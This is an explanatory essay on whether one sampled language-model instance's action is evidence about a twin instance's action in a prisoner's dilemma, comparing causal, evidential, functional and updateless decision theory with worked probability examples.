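# Whether one sampled model instance's action is evidence about a twin instance's action

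## Two instances, one prompt and independent draws

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two copies of one model can give different answers to the same prompt. Sometimes one copy's payoff depends on the other's answer. Decision theorists disagree about whether the first copy should then treat its own choice as evidence about the second copy's choice.

An *instance* is one run of a model on one prompt, with its own random draws. Its *twin* is another run with the same weights (the numbers training sets in the model's network), prompt and sampling settings, but separate random draws. Philosophers long treated cases of this kind as a curiosity, because no two people decide by the same mechanism. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that interacting AI agents already often run on one model family, partly because users all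 want one of the few most capable models. Exact twins are rarer, since they need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

### How a model samples its answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or symbols. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a loop. A neural network takes the prompt and the output so far and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats these steps until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

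The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one for each token. With z_i for the logit of token i and T for a setting known as the temperature, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula:

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the sampler can draw only two tokens, HOLD and SLASH, and the logit of HOLD is higher by 1. At temperature 1, it draws HOLD about 73% of the time. This falls to 62% at temperature 2, rises to 88% at 0.5, and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Operators often also remove unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping only the k most probable ones ("top-k") or the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold ("top-p") (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024, *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*).

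Many models write out their reasoning, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each possible text then has a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probability of holding is the sum over every text that ends in HOLD, rather than the probability of a single token. The weights, prompt and settings determine this sum. The probabilities of all the actions together are the *shared distribution*, which an instance and its twin have in common. The letter p stands for the probability of cooperating. A *sample* is the text an instance actually produces, including its reasoning.

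"In common" needs a small qualification, because hardware and the way servers group requests add unintentional randomness to the deliberate randomness of sampling, as Chauvin and colleagues describe. Horace He measured this effect in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token and every answer should match. He got 80 different answers. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". The cause was server load, which changes the order in which the chips add rounded numbers. After He rewrote the relevant routines to keep the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

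Twins on an ordinary server thus share a distribution only approximately. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that fluctuations in token probabilities can noticeably change the text at temperatures above zero, though they matter less for short answers and for probabilities near 0 or 1. But the text can change without p changing much, and Chauvin and colleagues note that at such temperatures sampling adds far more randomness than the hardware does. So treating p as one number for both twins is a reasonable idealisation.

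### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two stalls at a one-day fair sell the same goods. Each owner lets an instance of the same model set the price, and both instances get the same prompt. Before the fair opens, each instance chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold the standard price or slash it. If both hold, each stall makes a profit of 1. If both slash, neither makes anything. If only one slashes, its stall gets all the customers and earns 2, while the other is left with unsold stock and loses 1.

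| | Twin cooperates (holds) | Twin defects (slashes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Instance cooperates (holds)** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Instance defects (slashes)** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The instance's own payoff comes first in each cell. Each instance cares only about its own stall's takings. This assumption matters because holding costs an instance's own stall 1 and brings the other stall 2, so an instance that valued both stalls equally would hold even without the arguments that follow.

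Slashing earns exactly 1 more than holding whether the twin holds or slashes, so game theorists say that slashing *dominates*. Yet if both instances follow this reasoning, each earns 0, when each could have earned 1 if both had held. This is the prisoner's dilemma, called the *twin prisoner's dilemma* when the opponent is a twin.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) opens with a version for larger stakes. Two people who know that they reason in the same way choose in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the chooser would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000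 behind. The twin's choice corresponds to the prediction.

### Copies that must agree and copies that may differ

The case for cooperating is easiest to see with deterministic software. If two exact copies of a program with no randomness get exactly the same inputs, they do the same thing. Two of the four cells in the table are then impossible, which leaves a choice between 1 for each and 0 for each. The dominance argument still holds cell by cell, but it compares each possible outcome with an impossible one. Many people who accept that argument elsewhere find it hard to accept here.

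Sampled instances are not like this, because their random draws differ. They would be if they shared those draws as well. Corvelo Benz and colleagues do something close to this on purpose when they compare models: they run them from the same random seed, a procedure they call coupled generation. A model coupled to an exact copy of itself on the same prompt would produce the same tokens throughout. Coupling leaves each model's own probabilities as they were and alters only how the outputs pair up. For a pair of twins with p = 0.7, the two arrangements look like this:

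| | Both hold | One holds, one slashes | Both slash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared draws | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Independent draws | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Someone who watched only one stall could not tell the two rows apart, because that stall holds 70% of the time in both.

With independent draws, twins act differently with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% of the time when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9, and about 2% when p is 0.99. Twins with p = 0.99 agree about 98% of the time because each nearly always takes the more likely action. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that one twin's action is evidence about the other's.

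### Independence and the common cause

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines three senses of "independent". Two propositions are logically independent if every combination of their truth and falsity is possible. They are causally independent if the truth of one has no causal influence on the truth of the other. They are probabilistically independent, relative to someone's degrees of belief, if supposing one of them true does not change the probability of the other.

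The twins' actions are causally independent in every version, since neither instance sees or affects the other. Deterministic copies with identical inputs must act the same way, so their actions are not logically independent. Sampled twins' actions are logically independent when p is strictly between 0 and 1, since all four cells of the table can occur. Probabilistic independence is harder to determine because it depends on what the instance believes about p.

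If the instance knows p, the matter takes two lines. Write A for the instance's action and B for its twin's:

P(B holds | A holds) = (p × p) / p = p

P(B holds | A slashes) = ((1 − p) × p) / (1 − p) = p

Whether one instance holds or slashes does not change the probability that its twin holds. We can multiply the probabilities in each numerator because the draws are independent. If the draws were shared, the probability that both hold would be p instead of p × p, and the first line would equal 1.

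The causal structure explains the result. Chatzi and colleagues model each token as a function of two inputs, the distribution that the network computes and a random noise term that belongs to the sampler. For a pair of twins this gives two separate noise terms and one shared source:

```


┌──► action A ◄── random draws of A
weights, prompt, settings ──► p ────────┤


└──► action B ◄── random draws of B
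```

Neither A nor B influences the other. The weights, prompt and settings are a *common cause* of both actions, and a common cause can make two things vary together even when neither affects the other. Tobacco companies once suggested that a gene might cause both a desire to smoke and cancer, so that smoking would go with cancer without causing it. If that had been true, and the gene had explained the whole connection, smokers who already knew whether they had the gene would have learned nothing more about their cancer risk from lighting a cigarette. Philosophers say in such a case that the common cause *screens off* its effects from each other. A known p screens off the twins' actions in the same way, but when p is unknown, an instance's own action is evidence about the distribution it shares with its twin.

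The instance runs on the model's weights, but it does not know p just by running on them. To find p, it would have to add up the probabilities of a vast number of possible texts or watch many other runs on the same prompt.

### Four theories and the questions they pose

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. A causal decision theorist at the fair asks what posting this card will cause, given the existing chance that the other stall holds. Posting the card doesn't change that chance, and slashing earns 1 more whatever the chance is, so the causal decision theorist slashes, whether facing a deterministic copy or a sampled twin.

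Followers of **evidential decision theory (EDT)** choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. They therefore ask how likely the twin is to hold if this instance holds, and how likely if it slashes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example with prison terms. A prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. She faces 1 year if both stay silent, 5 if both confess, 8 if she alone stays silent and none if she alone confesses. She expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years conditional on silence and 0.8 × 5 = 4 conditional on confessing, so an evidential theorist stays silent, while a causal theorist confesses. The evidential theorist's reasoning depends on treating the prisoner's choice as evidence about her partner's. An instance that knows p gets no such evidence from its own choice, so an evidential theorist in its position would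 slash too.

Under **functional decision theory (FDT)**, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the function it computes, everywhere that function is computed. The agent asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees one return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure what the other will show for the same sum. An FDT agent therefore holds against a deterministic copy. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if the agent is nondeterministic, the dependence weakens but does not vanish. For a sampled language model, this leaves open whether the function's output is the word on the card or the probabilities from which the sampler drew that word.

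**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai imagines an AI that knows its own source code and considers what would happen, everywhere that code runs, if it returned one output rather than another for a given input. The AI never explicitly updates its probabilities on the input. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a later version, in which the AI first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, picks the best one, and then looks up its answer when an input arrives. Such a mapping is called a *policy*, and a *mixed policy* gives more than one action a positive probability. At the fair, the updateless theorist asks which policy would have looked best before either instance read the sheet, given that both instances will follow it.

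How far these theorists disagree about sampled twins depends on two questions. The first is what the instance knows about the shared distribution. An instance that knows p is 0.7 learns nothing about its twin from its own card, while one that knows only that p is very close to either 0 or 1 learns almost everything.

The other question is whether the instance chooses a sample or a policy. If it chooses only its own card, with p already settled, slashing always pays 1 more. If it can somehow choose p, it chooses for its twin as well, and the average payoff to each stall is

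p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 = p

which is highest when both instances are certain to hold.

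## The view that the action tells the instance nothing it can use

An instance at the fair could slash its price for either of two reasons. It could accept that its card is evidence about the other stall's card but think this evidence should not affect its choice, as causal decision theorists do for every kind of twin. Or it could think its card is no evidence, because it already knows how likely each instance is to hold its price. Even an evidential decision theorist would then slash, but only an agent that knows this probability can use the argument.

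### The causal argument for defecting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains the difference between evidence and influence with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads once, that is evidence that it will land heads again, but the first toss has no effect on the second. Sampled twins are like two tosses of such a coin when their shared probability p of taking an action is unknown. A causal theorist can therefore accept that one twin's action is evidence, even strong evidence, about the other's.

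She slashes anyway. Let q be the probability she gives to the other stall's holding. Her expected profits are

holding: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

slashing: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q

Slashing is worth 1 more than holding for every q. Suppose she begins with q = 0.5, then raises it to 0.9 because she notices that she is inclined to hold. Holding is now worth 0.8 instead of 0, and slashing is worth 1.8 instead of 1, so the good news about the other stall has added 0.8 to both options and left slashing ahead by 1.

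An evidential theorist who doesn't know p uses a higher q in the first line than in the second. Causal theorists object that this compares holding beside a stall that probably holds with slashing beside a stall that probably slashes, though nothing on the instance's card can change which neighbour it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperation with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious". Critics call acting for the sake of good news "news management", and Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, ask whether evidential theory's advice in Newcomb's problem comes from an irrational policy of news management.

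In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) calculates the expected payoffs in Newcomb's problem for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. With probabilities conditional on each choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. With causal probabilities, taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, however likely the million is. David Lewis, whom Price quotes, favored taking both because the chooser "would get his million or not regardless".

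The usual objection to this view is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Likewise, at the fair, pairs that hold earn 1 each and pairs that slash earn nothing. A causal theorist answers that the instance that held did better because its twin also held, and it could have earned 2 by slashing, while an instance whose twin slashed avoided a loss by slashing too. Some causal theorists concede that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, but they still consider taking one box irrational once the money is in place. A model instance cannot prepare this way, because training and the prompt settle its dispositions before it runs. Lewis thought the debate was hopelessly deadlocked because each side can consistently regard the other's best point as irrelevant.

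None of this depends on sampling. Howard Sobel argues that even a predictor who is certain to be right leaves the case for both boxes intact. The argument from self-knowledge covers fewer cases. For a p strictly between 0 and 1, the two theories compare as follows:

| Situation | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Known p, shared random draws | slashes | holds |
| Known p, independent draws | slashes | slashes |
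| Unknown p, independent draws | slashes | depends on the strength of the evidence |

### The tickle defence

The idea in the middle row goes back to at least 1982, when the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* that evidential decision theory gives the same advice as the dominance principle and causal decision theory, even in Newcomb's problem. The argument got its name from a thought experiment in which a chooser feels a tickle in the left little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. A chooser who has noticed whether the finger tickles learns nothing more about the money from choosing.

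Real choosers have no such finger, but Eells thought that rational ones always have a substitute called a *metatickle*, which is knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) gives the premise behind this, which is that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that the agent knows this. Whatever makes the agent predictable must then work through those beliefs and desires.

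In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) derives the result in a few lines. C is the common cause, T is the metatickle, A is the agent's act, and B is the state of the world that C also influences, which here is the twin's act.

1. Once T is given, C makes no further difference to the act: P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C).
2. The agent is certain of T, so for this agent P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
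3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A). The act is no evidence about the cause.
4. The act was evidence about B only through C, so P(B | A, T) = P(B | T).

The evidential theorist now has the same q in both lines of the profit calculation, and slashes.

Lewis accepted that no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He replied that a decision theory should also advise partly rational agents, who may not know how strong their desires are or may act on something other than beliefs and desires. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce its choice.

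Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reconstructs a different difficulty, raised by Brian Skyrms. In Skyrms's model, an agent gradually leans towards the act with the higher evidential value, and the correlation between act and prediction fades only as the agent becomes sure what it will do. An undecided agent in Newcomb's problem leans towards taking one box, and the correlation weakens until the two acts look equally good to it. Deliberation stops there, with some of the correlation left. In Huttegger's version, the agent keeps examining its own inclinations at that point, so the correlation keeps shrinking and the agent ends up taking both boxes. He grants that this fails when the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

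Sobel's objection, in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), concerns problems without a dominant act. In the example, a cinemagoer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal advertisement only when there is popcorn, and that he will go for popcorn only if the advertisement has worked on him. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn. If he deliberates as Eells recommends, he finds that going looks best, becomes surer that he will go, and so becomes surer that there is popcorn. By the end the correlation may well have disappeared, but he is convinced of something he had good reason to doubt. Sobel grants that the defence succeeds where the rational act is dominant, if deliberation removes the correlation. Slashing is dominant at the fair, so the popcorn case counts against a general agreement between the theories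 but does not undermine the argument about twins.

For a sampled instance, p can play the role of the metatickle. The instance needs to know only this one number, not a full account of its beliefs and desires. A p strictly between 0 and 1 also has an advantage over the metatickle, because both actions remain possible and the instance can condition on either. An ordinary agent that knows exactly what it will do gives the alternative probability zero, so probabilities conditional on that alternative are undefined.

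### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of evidential decision theory, tried changing the rule instead. His slogan, which Sobel quotes, was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." He advised agents to make *ratifiable* choices, which are those that still look best when the agents suppose they have finally decided on them.

Jeffrey's rule distinguishes deciding on an act from performing it. Suppose an instance learns that it has decided to hold. Its twin has probably decided to hold too. If the instance then slashed by mistake, the slip would not be evidence about the twin, so slashing would bring 2 and holding would bring 1. Holding is therefore not ratifiable. If the instance instead learns that it has decided to slash, it expects 0 from slashing and −1 from holding, so slashing is ratifiable.

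Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives an exact definition. An act A_i is ratifiable if, for every alternative A_j,

U(A_i | A_i) ≥ U(A_j | A_i), where U(X | Y) = Σ_k P(K_k | Y) × V(X and K_k)

The K_k are the possible states outside the agent's influence, here the twin's two possible cards, and V is the value of an outcome. The agent treats its choice as evidence when it estimates the probability of each state. It then compares the acts as a causal theorist would, keeping those better-informed probabilities fixed.

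Some problems have no ratifiable act unless the agent can randomise. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, describes a predictor who puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he thinks the agent will not choose. Once the agent settles on one colour, the other looks better, so only a fifty-fifty mixture is stable. Harper (1986), in *Mixed strategies and ratifiability in causal decision theory*, had already pointed out that ratifiable acts can require randomisation. Halpern proves that a ratifiable act always exists if the agent loses nothing by randomising and randomising is not evidence about the states. The proof does not apply if, for example, the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever he foresees that the agent will randomise.

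Mixing doesn't help at the fair. Slashing scores 1 higher at every p, so an instance that expected to follow any policy with a positive p would prefer to slash, and only p = 0 is ratifiable.

Jeffrey had given up the doctrine by 1983 because of a variant that Bas van Fraassen suggested. Suppose that if one prisoner slips between decision and act, the other will probably slip in the same way. Then even a prisoner who knows that both have decided to confess would take his own silence as evidence of the other's silence, and staying silent becomes the ratifiable choice. Sobel doubted that such a case was plausible, since strokes and traffic accidents don't happen to two prisoners in step. The case is easy to arrange in software, because two instances that draw their random numbers from the same seed "slip" together every time.

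### Demski's theorem

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, turned this line of thought into a theorem that fits sampled models closely. He regards it as a version of the tickle defence. His setting is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable (a *parent*) to another means that the second variable's probabilities depend on the first. For twins, it looks like this:

```
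                      ┌──► D  ──► action A
weights, prompt,  ────┤
settings              └──► D' ──► action B
```

D is the decision node, which holds the probabilities of the instance's possible actions, and D' is the twin's decision node. A causal theorist evaluates an action by cutting the arrow into it and setting the action directly, while an evidential theorist keeps the arrows and conditions on the action. The results can differ only if the action is evidence about something upstream that the agent doesn't already know.

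Demski makes four assumptions:

1. The decision node D fixes the probability of each action. The agent selects a mixed policy, and the action follows with those probabilities.
2. Every action keeps at least a small probability ε, so that conditioning on it always makes sense. Apart from this minimum, the agent gives probability only to actions with the highest expected utility, by either the causal or the evidential calculation.
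3. The agent knows D when it evaluates its actions. This is ratifiability for mixed policies.
4. D is the only parent of the action.

Observing A could only be evidence about the weights, and through them about B, by way of D. But the agent already knows D, and D alone sets the probability of A, so A is equally likely under every setting of the weights that produces this D. D therefore screens A off from everything upstream. Conditioning on the action gives the same expected utilities as intervening to set it, so both theories permit exactly the same mixed policies.

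Suppose ε = 0.01 and D gives holding a probability of 0.7. The instance knows this, so whichever card it posts, it expects its twin to hold with probability 0.7. On either theory, holding is worth 0.4 and slashing 1.4. Since holding isn't the best action, its probability may not exceed the minimum, and 0.7 does. The only policy both theories permit is p = 0.01, where holding is worth −0.98 and slashing 0.02.

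Demski describes almost the same case as that of sampled twins. He imagines an evidential agent that knows its own policy and explores, meaning it sometimes takes other actions at random. This agent won't cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma if the copy uses different random bits, because it already knows the copy's policy and is uncertain only about the randomness. For the same reason, it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can't foresee the random bits.

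### When the instance nearly knows its probabilities

Exact self-knowledge is a strong assumption, so Demski also gives an approximate version. Let d* be the true mixed policy. The agent must give zero probability to every policy d for which |ln d(a) − ln d*(a)| exceeds a small number δ for at least one action a. It must also choose by a rule that varies continuously with its beliefs.

Each policy the agent still considers possible then gives any action a probability within a factor of e^δ of the true one, so the probabilities that any two of these policies give the action differ by a factor of at most e^(2δ). Observing the action can't change the odds between the two policies by more than that factor. With δ = 0.05, the odds can change by at most about 10.5%, and this limit approaches zero as δ does.

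The effect at the fair is tiny. Suppose the true p is 0.7 and the instance thinks 0.69 and 0.71 are equally likely. It then gives its twin a 70.01% chance of holding if it also holds, and a 69.97% chance if it slashes. An evidential theorist values holding at about 0.400 and slashing at about 1.399, so slashing is still worth more by almost exactly 1.

But being nearly sure of p is not enough, because the condition rules out every distant value of p completely. Suppose an instance is 99% confident that p is 0.01 and gives the remaining 1% to a p of 0.99. If it holds, the two hypotheses become equally probable, because holding was very unlikely under the one it favoured. The chance that its twin holds is then 50%, against about 1% if it slashes. Slashing is now ahead by only 0.02, so a small doubt about which kind of model one is can undo most of the argument.

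The approximate version also bounds only how far the two theories' valuations differ. Demski notes that the stable policies of an evidential and a causal agent need not be close, although one can design decision rules for which they are. This matters little for twins, because slashing is better by a wide margin once the evidence is weak.

### Objections to the assumptions

One commenter objected that the theorem treats the decision node strangely. The commenter argued that if an evidential agent supposes it takes some action, that is excellent evidence about D, and therefore about D's parents, "and we still have ordinary EDT". This is correct for an agent that doesn't know D. It doesn't refute the theorem, because an agent that already knows D can't learn about it from the action, just as someone who knows a coin's exact bias can't learn about the bias from a toss. But the theorem does depend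 heavily on the third assumption.

Demski thinks this assumption is less demanding than it looks, because an agent could know its policy from its source code or from experience of similar situations. Whether language models have such knowledge is a separate question. He adds that causal theorists can't easily reject the assumption, since they have used ratifiability themselves to defend their theory against counterexamples.

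Another doubt is whether agents choose mixed policies at all. Demski concedes that mixed policies are something of an artefact, since an agent actually takes one action or another. He therefore offers a version in which D is the agent's own estimate of what it will do. For example, suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors and predict each other well. When Alice becomes confident that she will play rock, she expects Bob to play paper, so she moves to scissors, and so on. This keeps her uncertain about her own move. If her estimate is close enough to the truth, and depends continuously on whatever is upstream of it, it screens off her action as before.

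Language models partly fit the original version. The sampler draws from explicit token probabilities, and at a positive temperature none of them is zero, so each action has some minimum probability unless the operator removes unlikely tokens. But no step in the program calculates or selects p. Screening off requires only that p has a value and that the instance knows it. The further claim that a rational agent would choose the lowest permitted p depends on the agent selecting D.

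If the agent does select D, perhaps it should compare whole policies by their expected utility. Demski admits that this would invalidate his conclusion, because a twin would probably have the same D, so the evidential value of choosing one D over another can differ from its causal value. He answers that an agent that knows its D gives every other D probability zero and so can't condition on it, though he also calls this reasoning "much too fast". The question is crucial for sampled twins, because the argument for slashing compares two cards under a fixed p, while an instance that could compare values of p would prefer p = 1.

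### Influences on the random draws

In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski himself (writing as abramdemski, 2018) called the fourth assumption the hardest to accept. It requires great trust in the randomiser, because nothing outside the decision may influence both the random draws and anything else the agent cares about.

Sampled twins meet this condition well as long as their draws are independent. A shared seed violates it, and the evidential theorist then holds even when p is known, as in the first row of the table above. Server load might violate it slightly if two instances run in the same batch and the same rounding errors affect both.

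Demski defends the assumption with an argument about learning. An agent learns what causes what partly by experimenting. If something hidden influences its supposedly random choices, its experiments aren't clean, and it will probably learn the wrong causal diagram. In his later post, he argues more directly that causal and evidential expectations should match. He imagines a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's coin before playing, so the agent always gets 0. A badly designed causal agent still believes that the other side of the coin would have won, and expects ½ from each move. It could correct that error systematically, and Demski thinks a rational learner's expectations shouldn't contain errors it could correct this way. He acknowledges that none of these arguments is conclusive and that they cover only actions the agent keeps taking. An instance that almost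 never holds has little experience of what happens when it does.

### Why a perfect predictor restores the disagreement

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem knows that it takes both boxes 99% of the time and only the closed box 1% of the time. A predictor who knows only these probabilities expects it to take both and leaves the closed box empty. The agent then gets nothing when it takes only the closed box, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes. A predictor who can also foresee the random draw puts $1,000,000 in the closed box exactly when the agent will take that box alone. The causal theorist still takes both boxes, but for the evidential theorist, taking only the closed box is now worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, even though the agent knows its own policy perfectly.

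Skyrms proves a related limit with a "nice demon" that rewards the agent for acting as predicted, with 1 for one act and 2 for the other. The agent is certain that the demon predicts correctly, so it gives every mismatch probability zero. If deliberation raised those probabilities, the agent would be open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The correlation therefore persists through any coherent deliberation in which the conditional probabilities change continuously. If the agent settles on the act worth 1, the other act has an evidential value of 2 and a causal value of 0.

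Demski responds by revising the causal diagram. In his rough proposal, an agent should treat a fact as an effect of its action if learning that fact would change the probability the agent gives to the action. A perfect prediction would then count as an effect, as would the card of a twin that shares the instance's random draws. Causal theorists would therefore take one box when facing the perfect predictor and hold when paired with that twin. The drawback is that the rule allows an effect to come before its cause. The rule changes nothing for twins with independent draws and a known p, because learning the twin's card doesn't change the probability of the instance's own action.

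Demski concludes that an agent with enough self-knowledge has basically one way to evaluate its individual actions, and that this way leads it to defect against its copies. He doesn't recommend defection as a good outcome, but concludes that cooperation has to come from elsewhere, above all from choosing policies without updating on what the agent has observed. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study several versions of updateless decision theory in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

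## The view that the action is a data point about an unknown distribution

An instance may be unsure of p, the probability that the model takes a given action. It can then treat its own action as evidence about p, and so about what its twin will do, just as the first toss of a coin with unknown bias is evidence about the next toss. If the instance already knows p, it learns nothing about its twin's action from its own.

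### How independent draws become correlated

Suppose an instance thinks that p, the probability that any one instance holds, is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Before it acts, it gives its twin a 50% chance of holding. If it then supposes that it holds, the probability that p is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because holding is nine times as likely if p is 0.9 as if p is 0.1. The chance that the twin holds becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the instance instead supposes that it slashes, the chance that the twin holds falls to 0.18.

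The draws remain independent for each value of p. The dependence appears when the instance averages over the values it considers possible:

| | Both hold | One holds, one slashes | Both slash |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| p = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| p = 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| p = 0.5 for certain | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In both bottom rows, each stall holds half the time, but only an instance that is unsure of p expects the two cards to match more than half the time.

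The same reasoning works for any *prior*, meaning the probabilities that the instance gives to the possible values of p before it acts. Let m be the mean of the prior and Var(p) its variance. The instance expects to hold with probability m. It expects both twins to hold with probability E[p²], the average of p² over the prior, which equals m² + Var(p). Therefore

P(B holds | A holds) = (m² + Var(p)) / m = m + Var(p) / m

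P(B holds | A slashes) = (m − m² − Var(p)) / (1 − m) = m − Var(p) / (1 − m)

The difference between the two lines is the correlation:

ρ = Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]

This is also the ordinary correlation coefficient between the cards if we score a hold as 1 and a slash as 0. The covariance of the scores is E[p²] − m², which is Var(p), and each score has variance m(1 − m). In the example, Var(p) is 0.16 and m(1 − m) is 0.25, so ρ is 0.64, which matches 0.82 − 0.18.

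A little rearranging gives a formula that is easier to remember. With x equal to 1 if the instance holds and 0 if it slashes, the chance that the twin holds is

(1 − ρ) × m + ρ × x

So the instance should give weight ρ to its own action and weight 1 − ρ to what it believed before.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note on training the language model Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning (RL), gives another way to read ρ. The instance is uncertain about its card because it doesn't know p and because the draw would still be random if it did. The total variance, m(1 − m), is the sum of Var(p) and the average of p(1 − p), and ρ is the share that comes from not knowing p. In the example, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from not knowing p and 0.09 from the draw.

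The note also suggests a test for readers who think they know their own probabilities. They estimate how often they play Paper in rock-paper-scissors, and that estimate should go up whenever they play Paper, unless it is already 100%.

The formula also explains why an instance can be nearly sure of p and still have a large ρ. The instance that was 99% sure p was 0.01 and gave a 1% chance to 0.99 has a ρ of 0.49, while the one torn between 0.69 and 0.71 has a ρ of about 0.0005. The first instance's prior has a tiny variance, but its card is so predictable that m(1 − m) is tiny too.

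Two people can rightly disagree about ρ, because it depends on what each of them knows. If the fair's organiser has logged ten thousand runs of the model on this prompt, she knows p closely and treats the two cards as almost independent. The instance has not seen her log, so it can reasonably assign a higher ρ. Repeating the fair would not reveal any correlation, however often the cards matched. The organiser would find one only if she pooled results from many models or prompts with different values of p.

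### Exchangeable draws and de Finetti's theorem

This applies even if an instance has not thought about p, as long as it sees no relevant difference between one run and another. Draws are *exchangeable* if their joint probability does not depend on their order. For two twins, "A holds, B slashes" is as probable as "A slashes, B holds". For four runs, every sequence with three holds and one slash is equally probable. Independent draws with a known p are exchangeable. Draws with an unknown p are also exchangeable, though they are not independent for someone who doesn't know p.

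The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that the two ideas are closely connected. As Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon put it in *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory*, his theorem represents infinitely exchangeable sequences as mixtures of independent and identically distributed variables. For an endless series of holds and slashes, there is a probability distribution F over p such that, for any particular sequence of n runs containing k holds,

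P(sequence) = ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) dF(p), with p running from 0 to 1

Anyone who regards an endless series of runs as exchangeable has the same expectations as someone who thinks each run is an independent draw with a fixed but unknown probability p and has prior F over p.

De Finetti was interested in cases where it is unclear whether a "true probability" exists. A sampled model does have one, p, which its weights, prompt and settings determine. The theorem is still useful because it applies to an instance that has never formed a view about p. If the instance treats the runs as exchangeable, its expectations already imply a prior over p, and ρ can't be negative because the variance of that prior can't be negative.

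De Finetti's theorem holds for infinite sequences but not for finite ones (*De Finetti theorem*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). Suppose the organiser puts one HOLD card and one SLASH card in a hat, and each stall takes one. Both orders have probability ½, so the draws are exchangeable. But if one stall draws HOLD, the other must draw SLASH, so ρ is −1. No mixture of independent draws has this correlation.

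With more stalls the effect fades. If N stalls draw from a hat with N cards, the total number of HOLD cards is fixed and so has no variance. Writing s² for the variance of a single draw, this gives

N × s² + N(N − 1) × ρ × s² = 0, and so ρ = −1/(N − 1)

The correlation ρ between any two of N exchangeable draws can't be lower than −1/(N − 1), because the variance of their total can't be negative. This limit is −0.11 for ten stalls and −0.01 for a hundred. It approaches zero as N grows, so ρ can't be negative in an endless series.

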